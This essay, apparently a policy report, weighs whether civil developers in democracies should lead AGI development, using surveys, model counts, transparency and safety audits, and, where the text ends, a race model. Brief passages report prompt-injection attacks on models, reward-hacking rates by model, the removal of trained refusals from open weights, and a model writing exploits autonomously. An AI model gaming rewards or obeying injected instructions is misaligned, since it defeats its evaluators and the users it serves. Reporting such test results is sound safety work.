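# Should Universities, Companies and Civil Research Groups in Democracies Keep Leading AGI Development?

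## The argument and the developers it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. A handful of companies, most of them American, lead the effort to build it, and people disagree about whether they should. Some want a single national project like the wartime atomic bomb programme, some want several governments to build AGI together, and some want nobody to build it. Others think the work belongs with universities, companies and civil research groups (nonprofit research organisations independent of the state) in democratic countries. They say that these developers are open, that there are several of them, and that courts, newspapers and voters can hold them to account. They doubt that any of this would be true of a single state project or of a laboratory that answers to an authoritarian government.

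### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) quote this in *Unsocial Intelligence* as an example of a definition with values built in. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% with test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the last two definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general.

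Whether AGI has already arrived depends on how it is defined. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that it has arrived because generative systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper applied six approaches to defining AGI, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the approach that counts task performance. It failed under three others, economic definitions left it open for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour, and the sixth approach does not give a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and asks others to repeat it, so the exact tally deserves little weight. Regardless of the tally, whoever sets the definition decides when a developer can announce AGI, and such an announcement can move valuations and trigger or defer regulation. A company that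 writes its own definition therefore has a conflict of interest, much like a firm that writes its own safety standard.

### Where a developer chooses values and safeguards

Most of the evidence about developers comes from frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Building one takes the processing power, or compute, of many thousands of specialised chips. Compute affects who can take part more than how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first long stage of training as particularly sensitive to policies on access to chips and data, so a government that controls either one can influence development before training starts.

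The developer then collects text, code and images from across the internet and filters them. Filtering can remove duplicates, harmful content and dangerous knowledge, balance topics and sources, and bring in more languages. A safeguard is any rule, test, technical limit or outside check that exists to prevent harm from a model, so removing detailed instructions for growing pathogens counts as one. Developers also make choices about values, perhaps without noticing, when they decide how much of the text comes from state newspapers or is in Hindi.

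In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the training program adjusts billions of numerical parameters (the "weights") to make wrong predictions less likely. The model picks up a great deal from the data, though nobody writes opinions into it at this stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers have found that how developers curate this data greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do, and that careful curation can build in strong safeguards. It also concedes that web-scale datasets are hard to control, which means developers don't choose everything a model absorbs.

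A developer's choices about how a model should behave become explicit in post-training. The developer writes guidelines, people or other models grade sample answers against them, and further training makes answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Someone has to decide whether the model will criticise a head of government, which requests it should refuse, and whose instructions it should follow when a user's conflict with the developer's.

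More decisions come at release. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. They also filter requests, restrict access and watch for misuse. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the combination of safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring "defence-in-depth", meaning that if one layer fails, another may hold. Developers also choose how to release a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor users and withdraw the model. If it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run, outsiders can study the model itself, but the developer loses most of its ability to monitor or recall it. Outsiders can see directly what the developer chose to filter and reward only if the model is fully open, with its training data, code and methods published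 as well.

### Five kinds of developer

The table gives the usual arrangement in a democracy. Details vary a lot between countries.

| Developer | Who owns it | Who can dismiss its leaders | What it may keep secret | Which law binds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | A state or a charitable body, with no shareholders | Trustees or regents, in some countries a ministry | Little by custom, since careers depend on publication; more under defence or industry contracts | Education and charity law, grant conditions |
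| Company | Shareholders | A board that the shareholders elect | Weights, data and methods, as trade secrets, unless a statute demands disclosure | Company, contract, liability and competition law, and any AI statute |
| Civil research group | Nobody; a board holds the assets for a stated purpose | That board, which often picks its own successors | Nearly as much as a company, apart from its accounts | Charity or nonprofit law, which forbids paying out profits |
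| Government project (one state) | The state | Ministers or the head of government; the legislature can cut the budget | Anything the state can classify | Constitutional, administrative and security law, often with exemptions from the rules for private firms |
| Coalition project (several governments) | The member governments together | A council of their delegates | Whatever the members agree | Its founding treaty, often with immunity from national courts |

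The types of developer overlap. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter obliges its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, but shareholders still own it. A founder who holds most of a company's votes is hard to remove. Many universities belong to a state, so "public" is a poor synonym for "government project". A company can also become a government project without changing its name, if the state takes command of it. Nationalisation means a state taking ownership or control of a private developer, so it covers that case as well as outright purchase.

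The columns on dismissal and law change the most under an authoritarian government. A company there may have an ordinary board and shareholders, but the ruling party may still be able to remove its chief executive at will.

### The premises

The case for civil developers in democracies comes apart into five claims:

1. Openness exposes errors, because outsiders can inspect the work.
2. Several independent developers check one another.
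3. Civil institutions in a democracy answer to courts, the press, their own staff and voters.
4. Those features shape the values and safeguards of what the developers build.
5. The alternatives do worse.

The argument needs developers to produce different models as well as to be open and accountable. If an open and accountable developer produced the same model as everybody else, its openness would be no reason to prefer it. The ideas come mostly from two classic essays on how science organises itself, a manifesto by an AI entrepreneur and a philosophical critique of how people talk about AGI. None of the four makes a case for the large AI companies, and each contains something awkward for them.

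**Openness.** The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) with Nazi control of German science in mind. The paper lists four norms that science depends on. Under these norms, scientists judge a claim without regard to who makes it (universalism), treat findings as common property ("communism", in a nontechnical sense), submit to controls that reward honest work (disinterestedness) and doubt claims until they have seen the evidence (organised scepticism). Merton thought fraud was rare in science because fellow experts can check results, rather than because scientists have good character.

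Merton's mechanism needs disclosure and peers who can repeat the work, and a frontier laboratory may not supply either. He called secrecy the antithesis of common ownership, and he thought the norm of common ownership incompatible with treating technology as private property, citing an American court's ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. If a training run costs more than almost anyone else can pay, publishing the method helps less than it would in chemistry. It is also unclear whether scientists ever behaved as Merton described. *Merton Redux*, a spring 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how sociologists who went into laboratories from the 1970s on found researchers guarding their ideas and keeping quiet about findings. The essay defends the norms by reading them as a prescription for protecting science from authoritarian control. That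 may well be the better reading of Merton, but it doesn't provide evidence that openness works.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that disclosure helps mainly those who already have expertise. They draw on Ahmad Elabbar, who argued in a study of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that lay readers who are told about a value choice cannot work out a real alternative to it when its effects are subtle. They expect the same to be true of AGI.

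One could test the openness claim by comparing how long serious flaws survive in fully open models and in closed ones, and whether developers fix them after outsiders report them. The claim would be weaker if outsiders rarely found anything the developer's staff had missed, or if publication helped attackers more than inspectors. Even if true, it would not count in favor of a company that keeps its data, weights and methods private.

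**Several developers.** The classic argument against central direction comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares ways for a group of helpers to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If they divide the pieces among themselves, few of any one person's pieces will fit together. If each helper has a full duplicate set, the group does little better than its best member. They finish fastest by working on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each piece one helper places shows another the next move. If a single authority directs them, the group can do no more than that one person could. Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science virtually to a standstill.

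Polanyi supported his argument with a small example. In 1945 the British body that distributed university money asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects, to help balance research across the country. The lists went out, but the universities seem to have ignored them. The recommendation for a strong school of analytic chemistry never reached Polanyi, who held a chair of chemistry at Manchester. This is decent evidence that the planning was useless, but it shows little about what a state with money, chips and a deadline can do. Polanyi says he has set aside the work of industrial and government laboratories.

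The jigsaw analogy also fits commercial AI rather badly, because companies that hide their results from one another are like the helpers with duplicate sets. Polanyi was also writing about the speed of discovery, while the premise is about checking for danger. More developers might find each other's mistakes, or they might pressure each other to trade safety for speed, a problem known as race dynamics. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks that Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science deserve attention even if his main conclusions need moderating.

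The useful evidence is therefore how developers behave. The premise gains support when developers expose a rival's failures, or tighten their own safeguards after a rival does. Dropping a safeguard because a rival has released a system is evidence against it. Shared blind spots would also weaken the premise, because five laboratories with the same data and methods are not really five independent checks.

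Merton provisionally assumed that a democratic order gives science room to develop. He said that science is not confined to democracies, citing the academies founded under Louis XIV and Peter the Great. He also noted that the First World War turned German, French and English scientists into partisans who accused the other side of incompetence and dishonesty.

A democracy's own government can also pressure research. According to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the second Trump administration has cancelled peer-reviewed grants at the National Institutes of Health that included terms related to race, gender or sexual orientation, and has filled formerly independent committee posts with people who pass ideological tests. The essay sides with the civil servants it describes and relies partly on their accounts. Still, if it is right about the remedy, research is protected by spreading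 authority over many bodies, and a country can lose that protection while still holding elections.

Voters pose a particular difficulty because the argument's intellectual sources disagree about their role. Polanyi gave the popular will no part in the pursuit of excellence. He wrote of attempts to steer research towards public ends, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, by contrast, hold that the people whom AGI would affect should help decide what is worth building. Following the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, they treat democracy as a way for a society to think by means of inclusion, experiment and dissent, and they hold that problems of public interest need votes and discussion rather than markets. Neither a university laboratory nor a company meets that standard if it designs AGI behind closed doors.

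The premise would be supported if a developer changed what it did after a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation, a staff revolt or an election, and similar pressure failed elsewhere. Formal rights that nobody manages to use should count for very little. If an authoritarian regulator got equally strict safeguards by decree, that would count against the premise.

**From institution to model.** Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, makes the link between control and values most directly. Goertzel (2023), in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development*, argues that nobody can simply program human values into a machine. It has to learn them by working with people on things like education, medicine and science, so it matters who those people are and who is in charge. He wants open, decentralised networks under democratic control, and objects to corporate and government control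 alike. His examples of technologies that escaped both are the internet and Linux. (A network with no owner fits none of the rows in the table above.)

Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a decentralised AI platform, so he has a commercial interest in the approach he recommends. He admits that decentralisation is not good in itself and can foster "chaos, destruction and foolishness", and he puts his hopes in good design. He also asserted in 2023 that large language models could never become AGI, but his argument about control does not depend on that claim.

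Blili-Hamelin and colleagues link developers to what they build through the developers' goals. A developer that defines AGI by economically valuable work has ranked that work above other kinds, and one that wants a machine to pursue any objective it receives has decided against a machine that can question its objectives. These are good reasons to think a developer's outlook could affect the product. Researchers can test whether ownership and legal form make a measurable difference by putting the same questions to many models and checking whether the answers vary with the developer's country, owner or charter. Language and training data are confounders, so the better experiments change one factor at a time. If models from very different institutions turned out alike, that would seriously weaken the premise.

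### Three questions inside "the alternatives do worse"

People who compare civil developers with "the state" are usually asking at once whether the developer is private or public, whether there is one developer or many, and whether the state around it is democratic or authoritarian. The three answers can combine in any way. The United States, a democracy, has long kept two rival public laboratories for designing nuclear weapons. A single private company could hold a monopoly in a democracy, and several can compete hard under an authoritarian government, as China's AI companies do.

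Polanyi objected to central direction of research, so citing him against public ownership misreads him. He blamed Soviet rule for stopping research in genetics for twenty-five years. But he thought it made no difference whether research money was public or private, so long as scientific opinion guided it. He gave the example of British universities after the war, which went on choosing their own professors and problems even though the state had taken over much of the cost of expanding them.

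To show that the alternatives do worse, a comparison therefore has to change one answer and hold the other two fixed, as far as history allows. A secret wartime project in a democracy differs from a commercial laboratory in ownership, number of rivals and urgency, and any of these differences could have caused its failures. The premise gains support if government projects keep weaker safeguards than private developers in the same country and period, or if they lead to power concentration, in which so few people hold AI-derived power that others can no longer check it. Evidence against the premise would be a government project that keeps stricter safeguards than its private rivals, or a coalition project that ends a race that competing companies could not end.

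The best of the five developers may still be unfit to build AGI. Goertzel was answering an open letter whose signatories called for a pause in training the largest models and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues remark in passing that not building such machines is also an option.

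## Counts and audits of who builds general AI

Since 2017, researchers have tried several times to list everyone building AGI and sort them by type of institution. The early lists give reason to doubt that universities build AGI more carefully than other institutions. Other researchers have graded the largest developers on what they disclose and how they handle risk.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

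The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published the first list of projects trying to build general AI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 active projects, most of them academic or corporate. The academic projects tended to aim at advancing knowledge, while the corporate projects tended to have benefiting humanity as their stated goal and were more likely to work on safety.

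Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the survey with a wider search, in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They read the field's journal and conference proceedings and searched the web and scholarly databases. They also searched two sites that Baum had not used, Crunchbase (a database of start-ups) and GitHub (where programmers share code). They counted a project as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a blog post.

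They then read what each project had published and categorized it by seven attributes: type of institution, open code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. They rated a project's engagement with safety "active" if it had a dedicated effort, "moderate" if it acknowledged the problem without one, and "dismissive" if it argued that the worry was misguided. If the public documents didn't settle the matter, they wrote "unspecified".

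The wider search found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase from 45 came from better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 were already running in 2017, but Baum had missed them. Fitzgerald and colleagues put the corrected total for 2017 at 70, so the number of projects had barely grown.

Its make-up had shifted a little. On the corrected figures, academic projects fell from 21 to 15 between 2017 and 2020, while projects at private corporations rose from 32 to 39, or about half the total. The fall came mostly from professors moving on to other work. Listed companies had six projects in 2020, nonprofits also had six, governments had three and seven had no institution at all. (Four projects straddled two types, so the figures add up to more than 72.)

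Of the nine projects with identifiable military connections, six were at academic institutions, two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one at a company in Texas. The connection was usually a basic research grant from an American agency such as DARPA. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no sign of any military pursuing AGI for strategic ends. This is weak reassurance, because they could confirm the absence of military ties for only two projects, which left 61 unknown, and a secret programme would not appear in public documents.

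### Did universities neglect safety?

GCRI's summary of the 2020 survey sorts the projects into three clusters. The first is companies that were active on safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity. The second is academic projects that were not active on safety and wanted to advance knowledge. The third is many small private companies with various goals and no safety work.

The academic cluster is evidence against the idea that universities are the natural home for careful AGI development. A plausible explanation is that people who see AGI as an intellectual problem tend to think building it is worthwhile in itself, so they have less reason to ask what happens once it is built.

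The counts behind the clusters show a much smaller difference, though. Fitzgerald and colleagues found active or moderate engagement with safety in 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) and 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). If one more academic project had engaged at that level, universities would have come out ahead. Pure nonprofits had the highest share, with three out of four, but four projects are too few to support a conclusion. Baum's 2017 result points the same way, but 33 of his 45 projects are also in the 2020 list, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

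The coding also relied on what projects said about themselves. A company has commercial reasons to publish a page about safe and beneficial AI, while the website of a grant-funded project will mostly describe a theory of cognition. These self-descriptions can be misleading. Only three of the 45 corporate projects stated profit as a goal, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that the true number may be larger. Statements about safety deserve the same suspicion. Safety work may also have been undercounted, since some of the 38 projects (out of 72) listed as "unspecified" on safety may have worked on it without saying so.

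The survey's scope also seems to bias the result against universities in particular. It covered projects that were trying to build AGI, so the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies how to make such systems safe, went into an appendix. A university with a big safety group and a separate AGI project would therefore be counted as having an AGI project that ignores safety, while a company that did both within a single project would get credit for its safety work.

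The most serious limit is that Fitzgerald and colleagues left out most projects that did only deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks used to build today's frontier models. There were too many to check one by one, so they included only those whose developers said they were building AGI. They searched Amazon, Apple, Alibaba and four other technology companies and found no AGI project at any of them. They also warned that the landscape would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

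The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic attempts to simulate the brain, both based in Lausanne. Only the two companies went on to build frontier models. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched mainly in English and call their total a lower bound. Their survey is a good record of who described their own work as AGI in 2020, but it is of little use for understanding the developers that matter in 2026.

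### Who builds the largest models now

The best count of notable AI models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of them. Its staff choose each model by hand because it advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), uses this database to sort the models of 2025 by sector.

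| Who produced it | Notable models in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |
| Academia alone | 1 | 1.1% |

The count has no row for governments, so at most two of the 95 models could have come from a state laboratory working alone. The models were picked by hand, so the choices may be subjective, and Stanford HAI warns that the database is not a census. But a criterion based on citations should favour academics if it favours anyone, so selection alone seems unlikely to explain the ratio of 87 to 1.

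Universities look much better over a longer period. Since 2014, Stanford and Tsinghua University have each contributed to 26 notable models and Carnegie Mellon to 25, about twice Anthropic's 13 but far fewer than Google's 191. Industry's share grew steadily over the same years, so these totals mostly reflect a time when a university could still afford to build a leading model. Tsinghua is also a Chinese state university, so its total isn't evidence of how universities in democracies are doing.

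Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong with one each. Developers in democracies therefore lead, but by less than two to one, and China is already a strong second.

Universities dropped out mainly because of cost. Stanford HAI reports that the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and was equivalent to about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Training Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took more than 100 megawatts of power. The compute used to train notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude, and the models that used the most all came from industry. Exact comparisons have become difficult because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their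 largest models. Epoch estimates a model's compute from its hardware, its design or, failing both, its test scores.

Funding is as uneven as compute. Virtual Uncle, a blog that summarises the AI Index, puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures badly understate Chinese spending because they exclude Chinese government funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. State funding also makes "company" a less clear category, because a firm that depends on a state fund answers to a different owner than one that depends on venture capital, even if both have the same legal form.

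Public spending on computers could give universities back some of the access they have lost. State-backed investment in AI supercomputers is rising, according to Business Data Solutions' (2026) summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)*. But a university that trains its model on a government's machine depends on that government for access, so it is less independent than Polanyi had in mind when he defended scientists' freedom to choose their own problems.

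If leading means building the most capable models, neither universities nor civil research groups lead any more, though universities still train the people who build them. According to Business Data Solutions, the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the new graduates went into academia, reversing the flow to industry. That would give universities more researchers but not more chips.

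Universities and civil groups also do much of the checking. Stanford compiles the AI Index from Epoch's data. Academics at four American universities grade companies on transparency. Six of the seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, hold university posts. So the people best placed to hold AGI developers to account often work in universities, and they assess models that others built.

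### What universities and civil groups build

Universities and civil groups build smaller models, and the best known are fully open. One example is Apertus, which the Swiss technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in more than a thousand languages. Around 40% of the data was not in English.

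A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the larger Apertus that gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and applies stricter rules to it, once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. A flagship publicly funded model falls a little short of that threshold. Neither of the Swiss universities behind it is among the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI charts for notable models in 2025.

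The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, appears there with one model. Its OLMo series is probably the strongest example of what a civil research group can do. OLMo 3.1 Think, one version, has 32 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth of the 3 trillion in Grok 4. The developers removed duplicates from the training text, selected for quality and varied the data mixture between training stages, so they needed far fewer tokens than the leading models use.

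On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, OLMo 3 scored 78.1%, Grok 4 scored 92.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 94.3%. Stanford HAI calls OLMo 3 comparable to Grok 4 on several tests, including AIME, but that description is generous, because OLMo 3 got three times as many answers wrong (21.9% against 7.3%). Its score is still impressive for a model of its size.

A school mathematics test also fails to show most of the gap between Apertus or OLMo and frontier models. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. Mythos wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Neither Apertus nor OLMo has a comparable record.

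Fully open models let outsiders investigate how training shaped a model's behavior. Suppose somebody suspects that a model is too lenient toward a particular government. With a closed model, they can only ask it questions and study the answers. With an open-weight model, they can also examine its internal workings and retrain it, but they can't find out whether the slant came from the training text or from the graders who rewarded its answers. If the data and code are public too, they can search the text for state newspapers and read the examples used in post-training. They can then train a small version without the suspicious material to see whether the slant goes away. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool matches passages in a model's answer to passages in its training data.

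Outsiders can use the same access to check whether test questions leaked into the training data, which would make a score like 78.1% meaningless. Peers can also repeat the work, or at least a scaled-down version of it, which is close to what Merton wanted from science. Such access is rare. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code and only four had open-source training code.

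Open release has benefits beyond checking errors. A hospital or ministry can run an open model on its own computers, keep its data in-house and continue using the model if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. Speakers of languages that don't interest large companies can adapt a model to their needs. These are strong arguments for having open models, whoever builds AGI.

### Why nobody can take back an open model

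The same access has a drawback, because a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, and according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national-security grounds. Such an order would do little about an open-weight model, because people would already have copies that run without any contact with the developer.

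When someone downloads a model's weights, most of the safeguards stay on the developer's servers, because filters and monitoring are separate programs. The weights do include the refusals that developers train into the model, but anyone who has the weights can remove these with a modest amount of extra training. The licence may forbid this, but the developer cannot see who breaks it on a private machine.

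Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user then has to teach the model the missing knowledge. Even so, filtering only makes misuse harder. Whether openness also makes rival developers hurry is a separate, more theoretical question.

Some recent tests suggest that open-weight models are easier to attack even before anybody tampers with them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, published by iAfrica, reports results from the safety company Gray Swan. One of its tests was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the AI processes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Google's two best models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and against an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time.

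Keeping the weights secret did not guarantee good behaviour. Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, which means getting a good score through a loophole without doing the task. OpenAI's best model did this in 0.8% of cases, while Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%, a rate similar to those of the worst open models. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so OpenAI's first place should be checked independently, although Gray Swan says that it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings. The open models named in the report all came from companies, not universities or nonprofits.

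How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Stripping the refusals from a 32-billion-parameter model well behind the frontier probably does limited harm, because an attacker could find better tools elsewhere. Doing the same to a freely downloadable Mythos would be far more dangerous.

Universities and civil groups can currently publish everything with little safety risk because they are behind in AGI development. If they led it and kept publishing everything, they would be releasing the most dangerous models in the world with no way to take them back. If they stopped publishing, they would lose the openness that was the reason for preferring them. They could take a middle course, such as giving vetted inspectors access to the data and weights, but a company could do that too.

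### The transparency audit

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish about their main models. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT award up to 100 points across 15 areas. These cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model's own properties, and what happens after release. A high score does not mean that the model is good or safe.

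Exame (2026) reports in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 in the 2025 edition, close to its 2023 level of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies disclosed less than before about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models.

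Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers added new indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and at least two of those three scored poorly. So the 18-point drop is a bad estimate of how much any one company changed. The low 2025 average is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a comparison.

DeepSeek and Meta had low scores although both have released open-weight models, so a company can publish a model's weights while saying little about where they came from. Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI tended to score slightly higher. The code may have raised their scores, or companies with less to hide may have been more willing to sign it.

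### The safety audit

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and it published the 2023 open letter that Goertzel was answering. For its summer 2026 index it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release (6 indicators)
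- current harms, including safety benchmarks, privacy and military use (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling systems far more capable than today's (4)
- governance and accountability, including legal structure and protection of whistleblowers (4)
- information sharing (10)

Seven experts read the evidence and graded each domain from A to F, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. It used the American grade scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The table lists the overall grades beside Stanford HAI's count of notable models, which roughly indicates how active each company is at the frontier.

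| Company | Home | Overall grade | Governance | Existential safety | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ | 7 |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C | D+ | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | C (2.01) | C- | D | 12 (all of Google) |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | 3 |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | F | 3 |
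| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | F | 11 |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | F | F | 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | 4 |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | not charted |

No company earned a B overall, and none scored above D+ on existential safety, the domain closest to the question of who should build AGI. On this evidence, companies in democracies might be the safest developers available, but only because the others are worse.

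Political setting explains only part of the ranking. The top four companies are all based in democracies, but so are two of the bottom three. Mistral, in last place, is from the European Union, which the institute describes as a leader in AI safety regulation. On current harms, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and the Fs given to xAI and Mistral. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own leadership. Authoritarian decrees therefore seem to make companies adopt some safeguards, but judging by the overall grades, decrees alone don't seem to achieve much.

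The index also gives reason to doubt that leading AI companies are purely civil. In 2020 the identifiable military ties were mostly research grants to universities. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each gradually reversed an earlier ban on military uses, and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. American officials allege that leading Chinese firms also have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. A company that works for its country's armed forces is still private, but that work makes it a less independent alternative to a government project.

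Two of the indicators give some reason to discount the exact scores. One is whether a company's leaders endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. The other is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did, and they hold the top five places. Perhaps more responsible companies are more willing to answer, or perhaps a company that supplies more evidence gets better marks for the same conduct. Since each reviewer chose the weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much these factors affected the scores.

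The two highest scorers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are both public benefit corporations, but this is weak evidence that a public mandate improves safety. "Company structure and mandate" is one of the indicators, so a company may get credit for having such a mandate, whatever it does. A better test would leave that indicator out and compare scores on the rest, though with only nine companies the result would still be close to anecdotal.

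### Why the types of institution are hard to compare

Neither audit included a university, a nonprofit laboratory or a government project. The safety index also left out several large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, the company that did best on transparency.

If the auditors included Ai2, it would probably do very well on transparency, because it publishes what the index covers. It might do badly on safety, because many of the indicators concern tests for catastrophic capabilities and plans for controlling superhuman systems, and a small nonprofit has less reason and less money to produce either. Both results would reflect what Ai2 builds at least as much as what kind of institution it is.

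Developer size confounds all of this evidence. The companies with the most capable models have the most dangerous capabilities to test for, so they write longer safety frameworks and hire more people to work on them. They can also afford outside testers, and they face more lawsuits, journalists and regulators. If large companies have more safeguards than universities, the audits can't show whether that is because the companies are more responsible, their models need more safeguards, or they are under more scrutiny.

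The effect of a developer's country is hard to separate from the effects of its size and wealth. The three highest scorers on safety are all American or owned by an American company, and all have American capital behind them. Mistral differs from them in country, money and the number of notable models it produces, so its last place can't show that European institutions make developers careless. Z.ai's low score can't show the effect of Chinese institutions either, because Z.ai is also poorer than Google. The GCRI survey had the same weakness because it compared types of institution without adjusting for project size, even though its largest projects were more than a hundred times the size of its smallest.

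Developers of the same legal type also differ widely. IBM and xAI are both American companies, but their transparency scores differ by 81 points out of 100. Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI on safety. Given these gaps, it seems likely that leadership, customers and particular decisions affect how a developer behaves at least as much as its legal type does.

A fairer test would compare the safeguards that companies and other developers of similar size in the same country apply to models of similar capability. Only one of the 95 notable models of 2025 was purely academic, so there are almost no university models to include.

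## Formal models of competing developers

There are too few frontier developers for researchers to observe how one more rival, or a little more openness, changes the others' safeguards. In a mathematical model, researchers can vary one of these factors and hold everything else fixed. The results follow from the model's assumptions, so its percentages are useful for comparing cases but are poor forecasts.

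### The race model

Many later models of AI competition respond to the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be:

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
2. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
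3. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first.
4. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, even the least capable team possible can make up for its lack of capability by dropping all its precautions.

Teams also differ from a single careful developer because they care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity ranges from e = 0, where a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, to e = 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

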